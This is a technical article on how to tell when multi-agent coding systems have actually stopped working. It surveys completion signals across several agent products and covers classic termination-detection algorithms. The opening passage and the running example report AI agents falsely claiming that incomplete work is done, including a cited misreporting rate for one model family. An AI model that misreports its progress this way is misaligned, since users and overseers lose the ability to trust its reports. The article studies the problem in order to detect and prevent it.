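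Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but they cite OpenAI's view that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

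Running subagents in the background probably makes this cause worse too, although none of these experiments isolates the effect. Claiming success early saves the parent time only if it doesn't have to wait for its subagents. Background subagents let it skip that wait, and a grader who sees only the message from minute 7 would have no reason to give it a lower score.

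## What completion signals current agent systems give

At minute 7 the user had only the parent agent's sentence as evidence. A program connected to the same session usually receives more, such as events, exit codes and status fields, which the harness produces from its own records. These signals don't depend on the model's honesty, but most cover only one agent's turn or one connection, and the task may extend well beyond that.

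The meaning of these signals can also change between versions. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed how the terminal version of Claude Code handles slow calls to outside tools. If the tool's server runs the call as a long task, Claude Code now moves the call to the background immediately and gives Claude the result when it arrives. A program written in October that assumes such a call finishes before the turn does would now be wrong.

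The reply to the tool call that starts a subagent is easy to misread. In Claude Code, this reply has a status field, for which Anthropic lists three values: "completed" for a subagent that has finished, "async_launched" for one started in the background, and "remote_launched" for one sent to a cloud session. A monitoring program that counted every returned call as finished work would record C as finished at minute 0.

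### OpenAI's multi-agent API

OpenAI's multi-agent API, in beta as of November 2026, lets a developer's program start a tree of agents with one request. OpenAI runs the models on its servers. The parent agent is named /root, and subagents have paths such as /root/reviewer/tester. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents a run creates.

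The program receives a response containing a list of messages, tool calls and records of agents starting or messaging one another. The root's closing message is labeled final_answer. Subagents also produce final answers, which go to the agent above them, so OpenAI's sample code selects only messages with both the root's name and the label. Such a message shows that the root ended a turn with that text. Because the root's model wrote it, it is no better evidence that the task is finished than any other final response.

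A separate event, response.completed, applies to the response as a whole and does not name an agent. Its meaning depends on function calls, which agents use to request tools that run on the developer's side, such as a lookup in a company database. OpenAI's servers can't run these tools, so an agent that needs one emits a function call and pauses until the developer's program returns the output.

Over HTTP, a response completes once every active agent has either finished or paused for a function call. The program then runs any outstanding functions and sends the outputs in a new request, and the paused agents resume. One run can therefore span several responses, so the program has to check for outstanding calls before it treats a completed response as the end of the run.

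In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the root agent has to end its turn early. A user asks for a comparison of two proposals, alpha and beta, which the agents can read only through the function get_proposal.

1. The root starts two subagents, one for each proposal, and ends its turn without waiting for them.
2. Each subagent calls get_proposal and pauses.
3. Every agent has now finished or paused, so the response completes with two function calls outstanding.
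4. The program looks up both proposals and sends the results in a second request, along with the conversation so far.
5. The subagents resume and report, and the root compares their findings and gives the final answer.
6. The program finds no outstanding calls in the new response and stops.

The instructions tell the root not to wait in step 1 because waiting would cause a deadlock. The root would stay active until its subagents reported, the subagents couldn't report without the proposals, and the program couldn't supply the proposals until the response completed. In other versions of the sample, the root avoids this by calling get_proposal itself before it waits. It then pauses like the subagents, and their results are also available by the time it resumes.

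Any message the root writes at the end of step 1 comes before any agent has read either proposal. The sample prints the root's text as it arrives, so a user could mistake that message for the answer. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the message carries the final_answer label, which is another reason to rely on the check for outstanding calls.

In the payment-library upgrade, C's edits would probably be function calls too, because the code is on the developer's machine. The response with the root's "done" at minute 7 could then complete, but it would contain C's next edit as an outstanding call, and a program that checked for such calls would keep going. Work can still be running even when a response has no outstanding calls, because a function can return before something it started, such as a background test run, has finished. OpenAI's servers have no record of that process.

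For long runs and runs with many tool calls, OpenAI recommends using a WebSocket connection instead. It stays open in both directions, so the program can insert each function's output into the active response as soon as it is ready, while other agents keep working. But the response may complete while the program is still running a function or sending its output. The server then rejects the output with the error `response_already_completed`. The rejection includes the output, which the program has to resubmit in a new request that continues from the completed response.

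If a program quit as soon as it saw response.completed, that result would never reach the agent that asked for it. OpenAI's sample code prevents this by counting the outputs it has sent that the server hasn't yet acknowledged. It stops reading only when the response has completed and the count is zero, and it starts another request if the server rejected any output. This count is a small version of the check for undelivered messages that quiescence requires. An acknowledgement shows only that the server accepted the output, and the agent may not have acted on it yet.

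Agents inside the run can misread signals too. The wait_agent tool returns when the calling agent's mailbox has an update, so a root agent that has started two subagents and waits once may continue with only one report. The list_agents tool returns the status of every agent in the tree, but a finished subagent can start again because any agent can give it more work with followup_task.

### Claude Code run from a script

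A script can run Claude Code with the -p option, which makes it take a prompt, work with no person present and then exit. When the agent loop ends, Claude Code emits a result message containing the final text, the cost and a session identifier, but the process may keep running after that.

Background shell commands, such as the development server, can hold the process open for only about five seconds, while subagents can hold it open for up to ten idle minutes. Anthropic allows the five seconds so that a nearly finished command can still deliver its output. Workflows, which are scripts that coordinate many subagents, hold the process open as subagents do. A watch, which is a background process that sends Claude an event whenever something happens, also holds it open until the watch times out, by default after five minutes.

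Suppose a script runs the payment-library upgrade. The parent ends its turn at minute 7 and C finishes at minute 14, so the process idles for seven minutes and the parent gets C's report as before. If C needs until minute 18 instead, the harness stops it when the limit expires at minute 17 and drops its partial result. Any edits C has already made stay in the repository.

A script could easily miss that a Claude Code run hit the ten-minute limit. Claude Code exits with code 0 on success and a non-zero code on failure, but Anthropic doesn't document an exit code or message for runs that hit the limit, so a script can't safely rely on a non-zero code to detect them.

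A script can avoid this problem by setting the limit to zero, which makes Claude Code wait indefinitely, and enforcing its own deadline. If the script stops the run with SIGTERM, the standard request for a process to end, Claude Code exits with code 143. It leaves the current turn unfinished and records no result, so an overrun doesn't look like a success. If someone later resumes the session, Claude Code continues the unfinished turn.

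Exit code 0 does not guarantee that the task succeeded, even when no time limit is involved. If the configuration for an outside tool server is invalid, Claude Code skips that server and still exits with code 0, so the agent may have worked without a tool it needed. If an action needs approval and nobody is available to approve it, Claude Code can deny the action and continue. In its streaming output format, the final result message lists these denials. A script that checks only the exit code would miss them, and a denied edit could easily be why the job is incomplete.

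### Nested and resumed subagents

A subagent in an interactive terminal session waits for the subagents it has started, so C1 must have reported by the time C's notification arrives at minute 14. According to Anthropic, the same holds for a scripted run with fork mode on.

With fork mode off, C1 can outlast C in a scripted run, and C1 then reports to the main conversation. The user may have turned fork mode off so that Claude can wait for its subagents in an interactive session, which makes the end of the parent's turn a better signal of completion there. In scripts that use the same configuration, however, the setting makes C's notification a worse signal.

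Claude can also resume a finished subagent by sending it another message. The subagent keeps its full history and identifier, and it shows as running again in the task list and in the events that programs receive. A program that removes C from its list of running agents at minute 14 must therefore be ready to put it back. In an interactive session, one subagent can resume another, which then reports to that subagent instead of the main conversation. Claude can't resume the built-in search subagent, Explore, because it runs only once.

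### Hook events

A hook is a program, prompt or other handler that a user attaches to a point in Claude Code's operation. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes several hook events that sound like completion signals.

The Stop event fires when the main agent has finished responding. It doesn't fire if the user interrupts the turn, and an error in the connection to the model triggers a different event, StopFailure. A program that waits only for Stop could therefore wait forever.

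The input to a Stop hook includes a list of running background tasks, such as shell commands, subagents and workflows, and a list of scheduled wakeups. Anthropic provides them so that the hook can distinguish a session that is done from one that is "paused waiting for background work to wake it back up". In the documentation's sample input, the agent's last message reports that a refactoring (a reorganisation of existing code) is complete, but a command is still following a log file and a recurring build check is scheduled. Both lists are missing if the harness can't reach its record of tasks, so a program shouldn't treat a missing list as an empty one.

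At minute 7 of the upgrade, the list would include C. A hook could respond by blocking the stop, and Claude would then continue with the hook's reason as its next instruction. But Claude has little to do until C reports. The harness ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks, and the count resets only when Claude calls a tool. Blocking would therefore either fail before C finished or lead Claude to call tools just to pass the time.

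A hook is more useful at minute 15, when both lists are empty. A Stop hook that ran the tests then would find the two failures and send them back to Claude before the user saw them. Running the tests only when nothing else is active also keeps the results from going out of date, as they did at minute 6. The hook would check whether the task succeeded, which the Stop event doesn't establish.

SubagentStop fires when a subagent has finished responding, but it also fires for internal agents that Claude Code runs for its own features, such as suggesting the user's next prompt. A program that waited for two of these events could therefore conclude too early that T and C had both ended. Matching the subagents' identifiers would avoid this. The event includes the same two lists as Stop, but they describe the whole parent session, so an entry doesn't show that the subagent that just finished left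 something running.

The field for the subagent's last message may not contain its report either. Since version 2.1.271, some subagents deliver their report through a special tool before they stop. The field then holds only whatever closing text follows, so a hook that checks it for test results would read the wrong text.

The TaskCompleted event concerns items on a to-do list that agents keep. It fires when an agent marks an item as completed, but also when a member of an agent team ends its turn with items still in progress, so it doesn't always mean that an agent has claimed the work is done. Anthropic's sample hook for this event runs the test suite and keeps the item open if a test fails. With that hook, a closed item also indicates that the tests passed.

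Many sessions will rarely produce a TaskCompleted signal. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.268 the to-do tools have been available by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. On a newer model, a single agent with the default tools cannot mark an item as completed, so a program waiting for TaskCompleted would never receive it.

TeammateIdle fires when a member of an agent team is about to go idle after a turn. Other members may still be working, and one of them can restart it with a message.

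All four events fire while a hook can still keep the agent working. If a user attaches two hooks to Stop, one could record that the agent has stopped while the other blocks the stop and sends the agent back to work. A program that keeps such a record should check it against later activity.

Claude Code also sends an idle_prompt notification about 60 seconds after Claude finishes responding, provided the user hasn't typed anything and no background agent is running. Anthropic's description mentions agents but not shell commands, so the notification may fire while a long test run is still going in the background.

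Anthropic's *Session event stream*, which documents the company's hosted agent service, describes a similar event, session.status_idle. The event means that the agent has finished its current task and is waiting for input. It also includes the reason the agent stopped, which a program should check before treating the session as finished.

### Polling and callbacks

In a polling design, the parent agent learns the status of its subagents by checking on them. Docker's *Background Agents Tool* describes a design in which the call that starts a subagent returns a task identifier. The parent can later list all tasks with their status, view a task's output or stop a task. If the parent never checks, it can end its turn without learning that a subagent has failed.

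Docker has since added a tool that waits for up to 100 named tasks at once, for five minutes by default and an hour at most. Its main result, all_done, is true when every task named in the call has exited. Failed and stopped tasks count as exited, so Docker warns that all_done doesn't mean the tasks succeeded. The parent has to read each task's status to find that out. It should also check the output for refusals, because Docker automatically denies any action by a background subagent that would normally prompt the user for approval.

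The tool separates asking a task to stop from the task actually stopping. A task can have the status "stopped" while a second field, done, is still false because the task is shutting down. A parent that needs to edit the same files should wait until done is true. If the time limit expires first, the tool returns whatever results it has and leaves the unfinished tasks running.

The all_done field doesn't always show whether all of the parent's subagents have finished. If the parent started three subagents but names only two, the field can be true while the third is still running. It can also be false when nothing is running, because Docker deletes the records of old tasks once its history is full. A task whose record is gone is reported as "not_found", and all_done then stays false.

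Anthropic removed Claude Code's polling tool, TaskOutput, in version 2.1.277. Claude now reads a background task's output file instead. The file shows what the task has printed so far, but a pause in the output could mean that the task has ended or that it is still running.

Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which Cloudflare's software calls a function supplied by the developer when a background subagent ends. The call includes a status of completed, error, aborted or interrupted. A backup process looks for missed endings and survives server restarts. Cloudflare promises exactly-once delivery only when nothing goes wrong, so the function should be able to handle the same ending twice. By default, a run can last at most 24 hours, which stops an abandoned subagent from occupying a slot forever, but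 a parent that relied on this limit alone could wait a whole day.

### When the label is wrong

Because of bugs, a signal may not behave as its documentation describes. Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, reported wrong labels throughout 2026 on the company's forum.

hongweihu, in *Background task*, reports that background tasks always showed as "started" in a version from April, and that the main conversation sometimes showed as running too. A user watching that label would never learn that the work had ended. Cursor's staff replied that running custom subagents in the background was known to be unreliable, though they didn't address the label itself.

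A May version had the opposite error. Artemonim, in *Subagents false complete*, found that when a user opened a running subagent, the parent's chat showed that subagent as "Completed". Cursor's staff reproduced the bug and advised users to trust the subagent's own view until they fixed it. This error is more dangerous because the user may merge code that a subagent is still editing.

The first complaint in *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state* (Alan) is that a version from late July showed subagents as "Stopped" while the parent was waiting for them. Staff explained that the subagent was usually still working and that interrupting it could start a duplicate. Another user confirmed that the subagent was still working by watching the repository gain files and by logging the subagent's tool calls with hooks.

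But that user's parent agent never received the result and waited until the user interrupted it. The user suspected that Cursor delivered the completion message only after the parent's turn had ended, while the parent wouldn't end its turn until the message arrived. Staff confirmed that some parents wait forever, mostly for background subagents, but didn't confirm the suspected cause. They suggested running subagents in the foreground. The "Stopped" label still appeared in version 3.21.13, which a user in the thread described as the latest.

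Other reports describe similar mismatches. In *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews*, the editor showed that two subagents had finished, but the main agent kept waiting until the user pasted in their reports. In *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, the panel still listed three subagents as starting up, although their records showed that their turns had ended successfully. Polling can also give the wrong status. In a post headed *Bug*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports that the agent repeatedly checked a finished command and kept getting the status "RUNNING".

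People post on these forums when something has gone wrong, so the reports don't measure how often labels fail, and Cursor may have fixed some of the bugs since. But staff confirmed several of them, and they show that a label can mark running work as finished or finished work as running. A second source, such as the subagent's own record or its recent tool calls, is worth checking before a merge. New edits prove that something is still running, but a subagent can also go several minutes without making any while it reads files or waits for permission.

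### The signals compared

The table describes the documented behaviour as of late 2026, except in the Cursor row, which is based on user reports.

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API: root message labelled final_answer | The root ended a turn with this text. | Any subagent |
| OpenAI API over HTTP: response.completed with function calls outstanding | Every active agent has finished or paused. | The functions themselves, and then the paused agents once they get the outputs |
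| OpenAI API over HTTP: response.completed with no calls outstanding | Every active agent has finished. | Processes that the developer's functions started |
| OpenAI API over WebSocket: response.completed | This response has ended. | Functions whose output the program still has to send or resubmit |
| Claude Code: tool reply with status "async_launched" | The subagent has started. | The whole of the subagent's work |
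| Claude Code: completion notification | The subagent's run has ended, perhaps with an error. | Commands it left running, and nested subagents in scripted runs with fork mode off |
| Claude Code: exit code 0 from a scripted run | The process ended without reporting a failure. | Usually nothing on the machine, but the harness may have stopped unfinished work |
| Claude Code: Stop | The main agent has finished responding. | Anything in the event's two lists |
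| Claude Code: Stop with both lists present and empty | The main agent has finished responding, and the session has no recorded background work or wakeups. | The main agent, if another hook blocks the stop |
| Claude Code: SubagentStop | A subagent or an internal agent has finished responding. | Other subagents, and commands this one left running |
| Claude Code: TaskCompleted | An agent marked an item as completed, or a team member ended its turn with items in progress. | Any agent, including the one that marked the item |
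| Claude Code: TeammateIdle | One team member has ended its turn. | Every other member, and this one if a message arrives |
| Docker: all_done is true | Every task named in the call has exited. | Tasks the call didn't name |
| Docker: timed_out is true | The time limit has expired. | Every task that hasn't exited |
| Cursor: "started", "Completed" or "Stopped" label | Little without a second source. | The subagent, under any of the three labels |

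## How to know that all delegated work has stopped

Most signals in current products cover one agent or one connection, but quiescence is a property of the whole task. Computer scientists call detecting it "termination detection" and have worked on it since 1980, originally for programs spread over many machines. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) classifies 35 algorithms.

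In their model, a process is either active or passive. Only an active process can send messages, and a passive process becomes active only when it receives one. The computation has terminated when every process is passive and no message is in transit. If running commands count as processes, termination is the same as quiescence.

A harness that runs every agent on one machine and records every command and message can check all of this at a single moment. This is harder when agents run on several servers, or when a parent agent checks on them one tool call at a time, because the results then come from different moments.

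### Why asking each agent in turn can fail

Suppose the subagents in the payment-library upgrade can message each other, and a monitor checks on the remaining agents after C1 has ended.

| Step | Event | Still running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor asks T, which is idle. | C |
| 2 | C asks T to test the billing code again, and T starts. | C and T |
| 3 | C ends its turn. | T |
| 4 | The monitor asks C, which is idle. | T |
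| 5 | The monitor asks the parent, which is idle. | T |

The monitor concludes that everything has stopped, although T is running tests. All three answers were true when the monitor received them. Asking C before T would have caught this case but would miss one in which T woke C. Repeating the round can fail in the same way, because the agents can wake each other again between checks.

Receipts don't solve the problem either, because a receipt confirms only that a message has arrived, and the work it causes may still be unfinished. Suppose the harness returns a receipt whenever a message arrives, and an agent answers "idle" only if it has receipts for everything it sent. C gets its receipt as soon as its message reaches T, so C can still truthfully answer "idle" while T works. The lecture slides *Termination detection* include a flawed algorithm of this kind as an exercise.

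### Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm

*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979; journal version 1980) solves this by making each agent hold back one acknowledgement until its work is over. The algorithm covers any computation that starts in one place and spreads by messages. A user's request to a parent agent fits that description if every start, report and follow-up counts as a message.

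Each agent has two counts, which the harness can keep for it. The "in" count is the number of messages the agent has received and not yet acknowledged. The "out" count is the number it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet. Both start at zero, and the rules are as follows:

1. When a message reaches an agent whose counts are both zero, the agent records the sender as its waker. Textbooks usually call the waker the "parent", but it can be any agent.
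2. An agent can acknowledge other messages at any time, as long as it leaves the waker's message until last.
3. An agent acknowledges the waker's message only when it is idle, its in count is 1 and its out count is 0. Both counts are then zero, and it forgets its waker.
4. The harness, which passed the user's request to the parent agent, declares that the task has stopped when the parent acknowledges that request.

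The table shows the payment-library upgrade under these rules, with each agent's counts written as in/out at the end of the step.

| Minute | Event | Parent | T | C | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness delivers the request, and the parent starts T and C. | 1/2 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 0/0 |
| 3 | C starts C1. | 1/2 | 1/0 | 1/1 | 1/0 |
| 6 | T reports, and the parent acknowledges the report. T is idle and acknowledges its start message. | 1/1 | 0/0 | 1/1 | 1/0 |
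| 7 | The parent tells the user that the upgrade is done and goes idle. | 1/1 | 0/0 | 1/1 | 1/0 |
| 12 | C1 reports, C acknowledges the report, and C1 acknowledges its start message. | 1/1 | 0/0 | 1/0 | 0/0 |
| 14 | C sends its report and goes idle. | 1/1 | 0/0 | 1/1 | 0/0 |
| 15 | The parent acknowledges C's report, and C acknowledges its start message. The parent replies, goes idle and acknowledges the request. | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

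At minute 7 the parent is idle, but its out count is 1, so it can't acknowledge the request. At minute 14 no agent is running, but C's out count is 1 because the parent hasn't yet read the completion notification. At minute 15 the task becomes quiescent, and the harness immediately declares that it has stopped.

The algorithm also handles the case in which the monitor failed. When C asks T to test the billing code again, T's counts are zero, so C becomes T's waker and C's out count rises by one. C can't acknowledge its own start message until T has finished, and the parent can't acknowledge the request until C has acknowledged that message.

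Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the method never declares the work finished too early and always declares it finished eventually. It can't declare too early because every agent with a nonzero count has a waker it hasn't yet acknowledged, and the chain of wakers from any such agent leads to the harness. The chain can't loop, because an agent gets a waker only when its counts are zero, and it can't be another agent's waker then. Once the harness has received its acknowledgement, no such chain remains, so every agent has stopped.

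We can prove that the scheme always declares the work finished by comparing the total in and out counts. Once the work has stopped, each acknowledgement reduces the number of outstanding messages, so the acknowledgements must end. When no agent is allowed to send another acknowledgement, each agent has either in = 0, or in = 1 and out > 0, so in ≤ out either way. Each outstanding message adds one to its receiver's in count and one to its sender's out count, so the totals are equal, and therefore in = out for every agent and for the harness. The harness receives no ordinary messages, so its in count is 0. Its out count must then be 0 too, which means its request has been acknowledged.

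The upgrade takes seven messages (the request, three starts and three reports) and seven acknowledgements. According to Matocha and Camp, one acknowledgement per message is about the fewest extra messages possible in the worst case, because a 1986 proof shows that their number must grow in proportion to the number of ordinary messages.

### Mattern's four counters

Mattern (1987), in *Algorithms for distributed termination detection*, counts messages and leaves out the individual acknowledgements. In the four-counter method, a monitor goes round all the agents twice, starting the second round after the first has ended. Each agent waits until it is idle and then gives the number of messages it has sent and received so far. If S₁ and R₁ are the totals sent and received in the first round, and S₂ and R₂ those in the second, the task has stopped when

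S₁ = R₁ = S₂ = R₂.

Matching totals of sent and received messages in a single round don't prove that all work has stopped. *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a process reports its counts before sending a message, the monitor can miss the sending but still count the arrival. That error can cancel out another message whose sending the monitor counted but whose arrival it missed, making the totals match.

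Suppose the monitor visits T, C1, C and the parent in that order. Just after it leaves T, C asks T to rerun the tests, T sends the parent a note that it has started, and C reports and goes idle. The monitor has missed one message that T received and one that T sent. Leaving out the user's request, the totals for messages sent and received therefore both come to 7, although T is still running. In the second round, T answers the monitor only after it has finished and reported again, and both totals come to 9. These differ from the first round's totals, so the monitor does a third round. If nothing else has happened, it gets 9 and 9 again, which match the second round.

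The test works because counts never go down. If the totals are the same in both rounds, no agent sent or received a message between its two answers. Every agent was idle when it first answered and got no message that could wake it. Because the sent and received totals are equal, no message is still on its way.

Going round repeatedly can be wasteful on a large network, but in practice the overhead can be tiny. In *An Efficient Parallel Termination Detection Algorithm*, Baker, Crivelli and Jessup (2004) tested a related counting method on a job designed to show its overhead, in which two processors kept handing work back to each other. On 8 to 512 processors, detection added at most about 0.2% to the running time. Neither kind of algorithm would noticeably slow a handful of agents whose every step takes seconds.

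### Where agents break the assumptions

Both methods assume that every message arrives, that no agent crashes and that all work appears in the counts. Each assumption can fail in a multi-agent system, and some of the resulting errors are more dangerous than others.

A lost completion notification leaves the parent waiting. If C's report never arrived, C's out count would stay at 1, the parent could never acknowledge the request, and the harness would never declare the task stopped. A model call that hangs has the same effect, because the agent that made it never becomes idle. Someone has to investigate both failures, but neither produces a false completion signal that could lead someone to merge unfinished code.

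Unrecorded work causes the opposite error. Suppose T runs a script that starts a long test as an independent program that the harness doesn't track. T goes idle, its counts reach zero, and the algorithm signals that work has stopped while the test is still writing files. A scheduled wakeup would cause the same error if the harness didn't count it as an undelivered message.

The harness should keep the counts itself, because a model may be wrong about whether its work has ended. When Matocha and Camp were writing, no termination detection algorithm could handle processes that gave false information about themselves.

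If C crashed at minute 8, C1 would become an orphaned subagent, still editing files with no parent agent to report to. Matocha and Camp describe a version of Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm in which the process coordinating the computation adopts such orphans. The coordinator also has to collect any messages the crashed process had sent, and another process has to take over if the coordinator itself crashes. Even with adoption, the coordinator may declare that everything has stopped before it hears from the orphan.

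In *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) adapt a classic method in which a token carrying a message count travels round a ring of machines. They split the count by machine so that the others can discard a crashed machine's share. All such methods need some way to detect crashes.

### A slow agent and a dead one

If there is no limit on how long an agent may take to reply, nobody can be certain that a silent agent has stopped running, because an agent that will reply in an hour is just as silent now.

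*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982; journal version 1985) considers processes that must agree on a single binary value when messages can take any length of time. It proves that if even one process might fail, every possible procedure can run forever without reaching agreement. The blog post *more on fischer lynch patterson and the parrot theorem* (2016) mocks this result as the tautology that anyone who can't tell a failed process from a slow one can't tell a failed process from a slow one. The criticism is fair about the paper's starting assumption, but it took a proof to show that this assumption makes it impossible to guarantee agreement.

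Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* notes that the impossibility proof rules out only an algorithm that copes with all single failures, so an algorithm may still cope with many of them. But termination detection offers no way around the proof, since Matocha and Camp argue informally that detecting termination is harder than reaching agreement.

Practical systems work around the result by assuming something about timing. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg formalised this in 1996 with the failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong and can change. They proved that processes can reach agreement with a quite unreliable detector, provided that most processes keep working, the detector eventually suspects every crashed process, and it eventually stops suspecting at least one working process. A system that relies on such a detector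 must tolerate false suspicions.

A timeout is a simple failure detector that limits how long the harness waits for a signal from an agent. When it expires, the agent may have stopped or may still be working. A shorter timeout reduces the time spent waiting for dead agents but increases the risk of interrupting healthy ones.

Suppose the parent gives up on C at minute 10 and starts a replacement. If C was only slow, two subagents are now making the same edits in the same repository. Before starting the replacement, the parent should confirm that C has stopped or give the new subagent a separate copy of the files. With separate copies, wrongly assuming that C has stopped wastes some work but doesn't corrupt the result.

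### How Hermes Agent detects stuck subagents

Hermes Agent, a harness from the AI company Nous Research, no longer limits a subagent's total running time by default. According to the company's *Subagent Delegation*, early versions stopped every subagent after 300 seconds, and later ones after 600, but these limits kept killing subagents that were busy with deep code reviews or large research jobs.

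The harness monitors signs of activity, such as calls to the model, changes of tool and each piece of text the model produces. It interrupts a background subagent after 450 seconds without activity, or 1,200 seconds if the subagent is inside a tool call. The subagent then has 120 seconds to return partial results. If it doesn't, the harness records it as "stalled" and notifies the session that started it.

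This is a better test than total running time, but it can still misjudge whether a subagent is making progress. A test command that was working properly but showed no sign of activity for 25 minutes would exceed the 1,200-second (20-minute) limit. A subagent that kept repeating the same useless search would look active and continue until it reached a separate limit, which is 250 rounds of tool calls by default. The result then includes a note that the subagent ran out of rounds, so the parent agent doesn't mistake it for a completed job.

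A "stalled" status also shows that the harness has given up on a subagent more than it shows what the subagent is doing. Nous Research says a subagent that never returns is "force-finalized", which frees its slot for new work. A parent agent shouldn't take that as proof that the subagent can no longer edit anything.

Hermes reports a more accurate status after its own process crashes. It doesn't resume the subagents that were running, and it records them as "unknown" because it can't confirm whether actions they had begun took effect. That is the right status for C if the harness crashed partway through C's nine edits. Someone would then have to check the files before deciding whether to run the cleanup again.

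### Two reviews that nobody received

In *Your subagent finished — you just could not hear it* (rulestack), a developer describes the opposite mistake, in which a team gave up on agents that had finished. The team had started two agents in Claude Code to review some work. When no answer came, it declared both unresponsive, reviewed the work with the main agent and published it. Hours later, when the main agent's turn ended, both verdicts arrived at once.

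One reviewer had written its verdict as ordinary text, which went only into its own record, because a member of an agent team has to call a messaging tool to reach its parent. The other reviewer had used that tool and received confirmation that the message was sent, but the harness held the message until the end of the parent's turn, which lasted hours.

A longer timeout wouldn't have helped, because nothing could arrive while the parent was still waiting in the same turn. The parent only had to end its turn or read the reviewers' records on disk. When the team checked those records, it recovered the verdicts in five minutes. They contained two findings that the main agent had missed, including a factual error that the team had already published.

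The team now tells each reviewer to write its verdict to a named file, which the parent can read during its turn. The team also reads an agent's record before declaring the agent unresponsive, and uses a foreground subagent when it needs the answer before the turn ends. This is one team's account, but its advice applies wherever a harness delivers messages only between turns. Hermes also delivers them this way, so Nous Research tells parents to end their turn instead of repeatedly checking on subagents.

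### Structured concurrency

Programmers can avoid much of this detection work by preventing tasks from outliving the code that started them. Martin Sústrik named this approach structured concurrency in 2016, and Nathaniel J. Smith made the best-known case for it in a 2018 essay, *Notes on structured concurrency*. A program opens a block, starts tasks inside it and can't leave the block until all of them have ended. Anyone reading the code after the block therefore knows that none of those tasks are still running.

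In the payment-library upgrade, the parent would start T and C inside a block, and C would start C1 inside its own block. C couldn't end before C1 did at minute 12, and the parent couldn't leave its block before C ended at minute 14. The parent therefore couldn't send the message "The upgrade is done and all tests pass" at minute 7. It could still send it at minute 14 without rerunning the tests, because the rule controls when the parent can send the message but doesn't make it read the reports properly.

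Smith's version lets a task outlive the function that starts it. The caller can pass its own block to the function, which then starts the task in that block. The task now belongs to the caller's block and must end before that block does. By passing the block, the caller opts in to waiting for the task.

Waiting can stop the work altogether, as well as delay the user. Bosilca and colleagues reject a similar approach for scientific computing because waiting tasks can use up the resources needed by the tasks they are waiting for. If a system can run only three agents at once, and all three are waiting for subagents that haven't started, none of them can ever continue. A harness can prevent this by not counting waiting agents towards the limit.

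In interactive sessions, Hermes, like Claude Code, applies the rule to nested subagents but not to the top-level agent, which remains free to talk to the user. This distinction is sensible because a nested subagent has no user to talk to. When Hermes answers a single prompt and exits, the top-level agent also waits for its subagents, because it will have no later turn in which to receive their results.

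### Cancellation and ownership

A block that can't end until its tasks do needs a way to stop them, or one hung task would hold up everything above it. Structured concurrency therefore passes cancellation down the tree. T, C and C1 all receive the request if someone cancels the parent's block. In Smith's design, a task's failure also cancels its siblings, and the error goes up to the code that opened the block.

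<br>

Hermes follows the same pattern when a user stops a session. It interrupts the subagents, starting with the workers that other subagents are waiting for, and passes their partial results up the tree. Each subagent returns the status "interrupted" and the last text it produced. If the parent itself stops a subagent, the request takes effect only at the subagent's next step, so a tool call that is already running can still change files. Cancelling also does not undo earlier edits.

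Commands need owners too. In Hermes, a background process belongs to the agent that started it, and the harness kills any that remain when that agent finishes. It doesn't touch processes belonging to the parent or to sibling agents, even if they share a terminal environment. A subagent with a process still running can do one of three things before it finishes:

- wait for the process and report the result;
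- kill it;
- hand it to the parent, with one sentence on its purpose.

A subagent can hand over up to three running processes that it owns. Mentioning a process's identifier in its report doesn't transfer ownership. If the subagent leaves a process running without handing it over, the harness kills the process and lists it in the result under "orphaned_processes". The parent therefore learns that the process is gone, even if the subagent's report describes it as running.

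This rule closes the gap that shell commands leave in other systems. C's completion notification would then also mean that C had left no recorded command running except those it had openly handed over. Handing over a command works much like declaring a development server that should outlive the task. However, if a subagent starts a long build and finishes without waiting for it, the harness will kill the build even if the parent needed it.

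### The case for subagents that outlive a turn

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, argues for giving subagents more independence. In *Running Subagents in the Background*, Lovell and Francis (2026) point out that a parent agent blocked for an hour can't act on a change of priorities from the user, tell one subagent what another has found, or correct one that is going in the wrong direction.

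Lovell and Francis also write that subagents can't run concurrently when the parent waits for them. LangChain's current documentation contradicts this, describing such subagents as "parallel but blocking".

LangChain's alternative gives the parent five tools for starting a task, checking it, sending it new instructions, cancelling it and listing all tasks. Each subagent runs on a server with its own conversation and can keep running after the parent's turn ends. In April, the parent had to check on a task to learn that it had finished. According to LangChain's *Async subagents*, subagents on the company's Agent Server now also send notifications. A busy parent receives them before its next call to the model, so rulestack's verdicts wouldn't have waited hours for a long turn to end.

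A subagent that finishes or fails can wake an idle parent only if both run on the same deployment and the subagent was built with LangChain's Deep Agents software. A subagent waiting for input or approval doesn't wake the parent at all. If C stopped for approval at minute 8, just after the parent's reply, the parent would detect this only when something else started its next turn. The application itself has to show such requests to the user, or C could wait all weekend.

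By default, steering a subagent with new instructions interrupts its current run and starts another with the full conversation plus the new message. A beta setting queues the instructions instead. Either way, the task keeps its identifier and, as in Claude Code, can start again after it has finished. Hermes adds new instructions at the subagent's next step without interrupting the tool call in progress. If the subagent finishes first, its result includes the undelivered instructions, so the parent can see that the work followed the old instructions.

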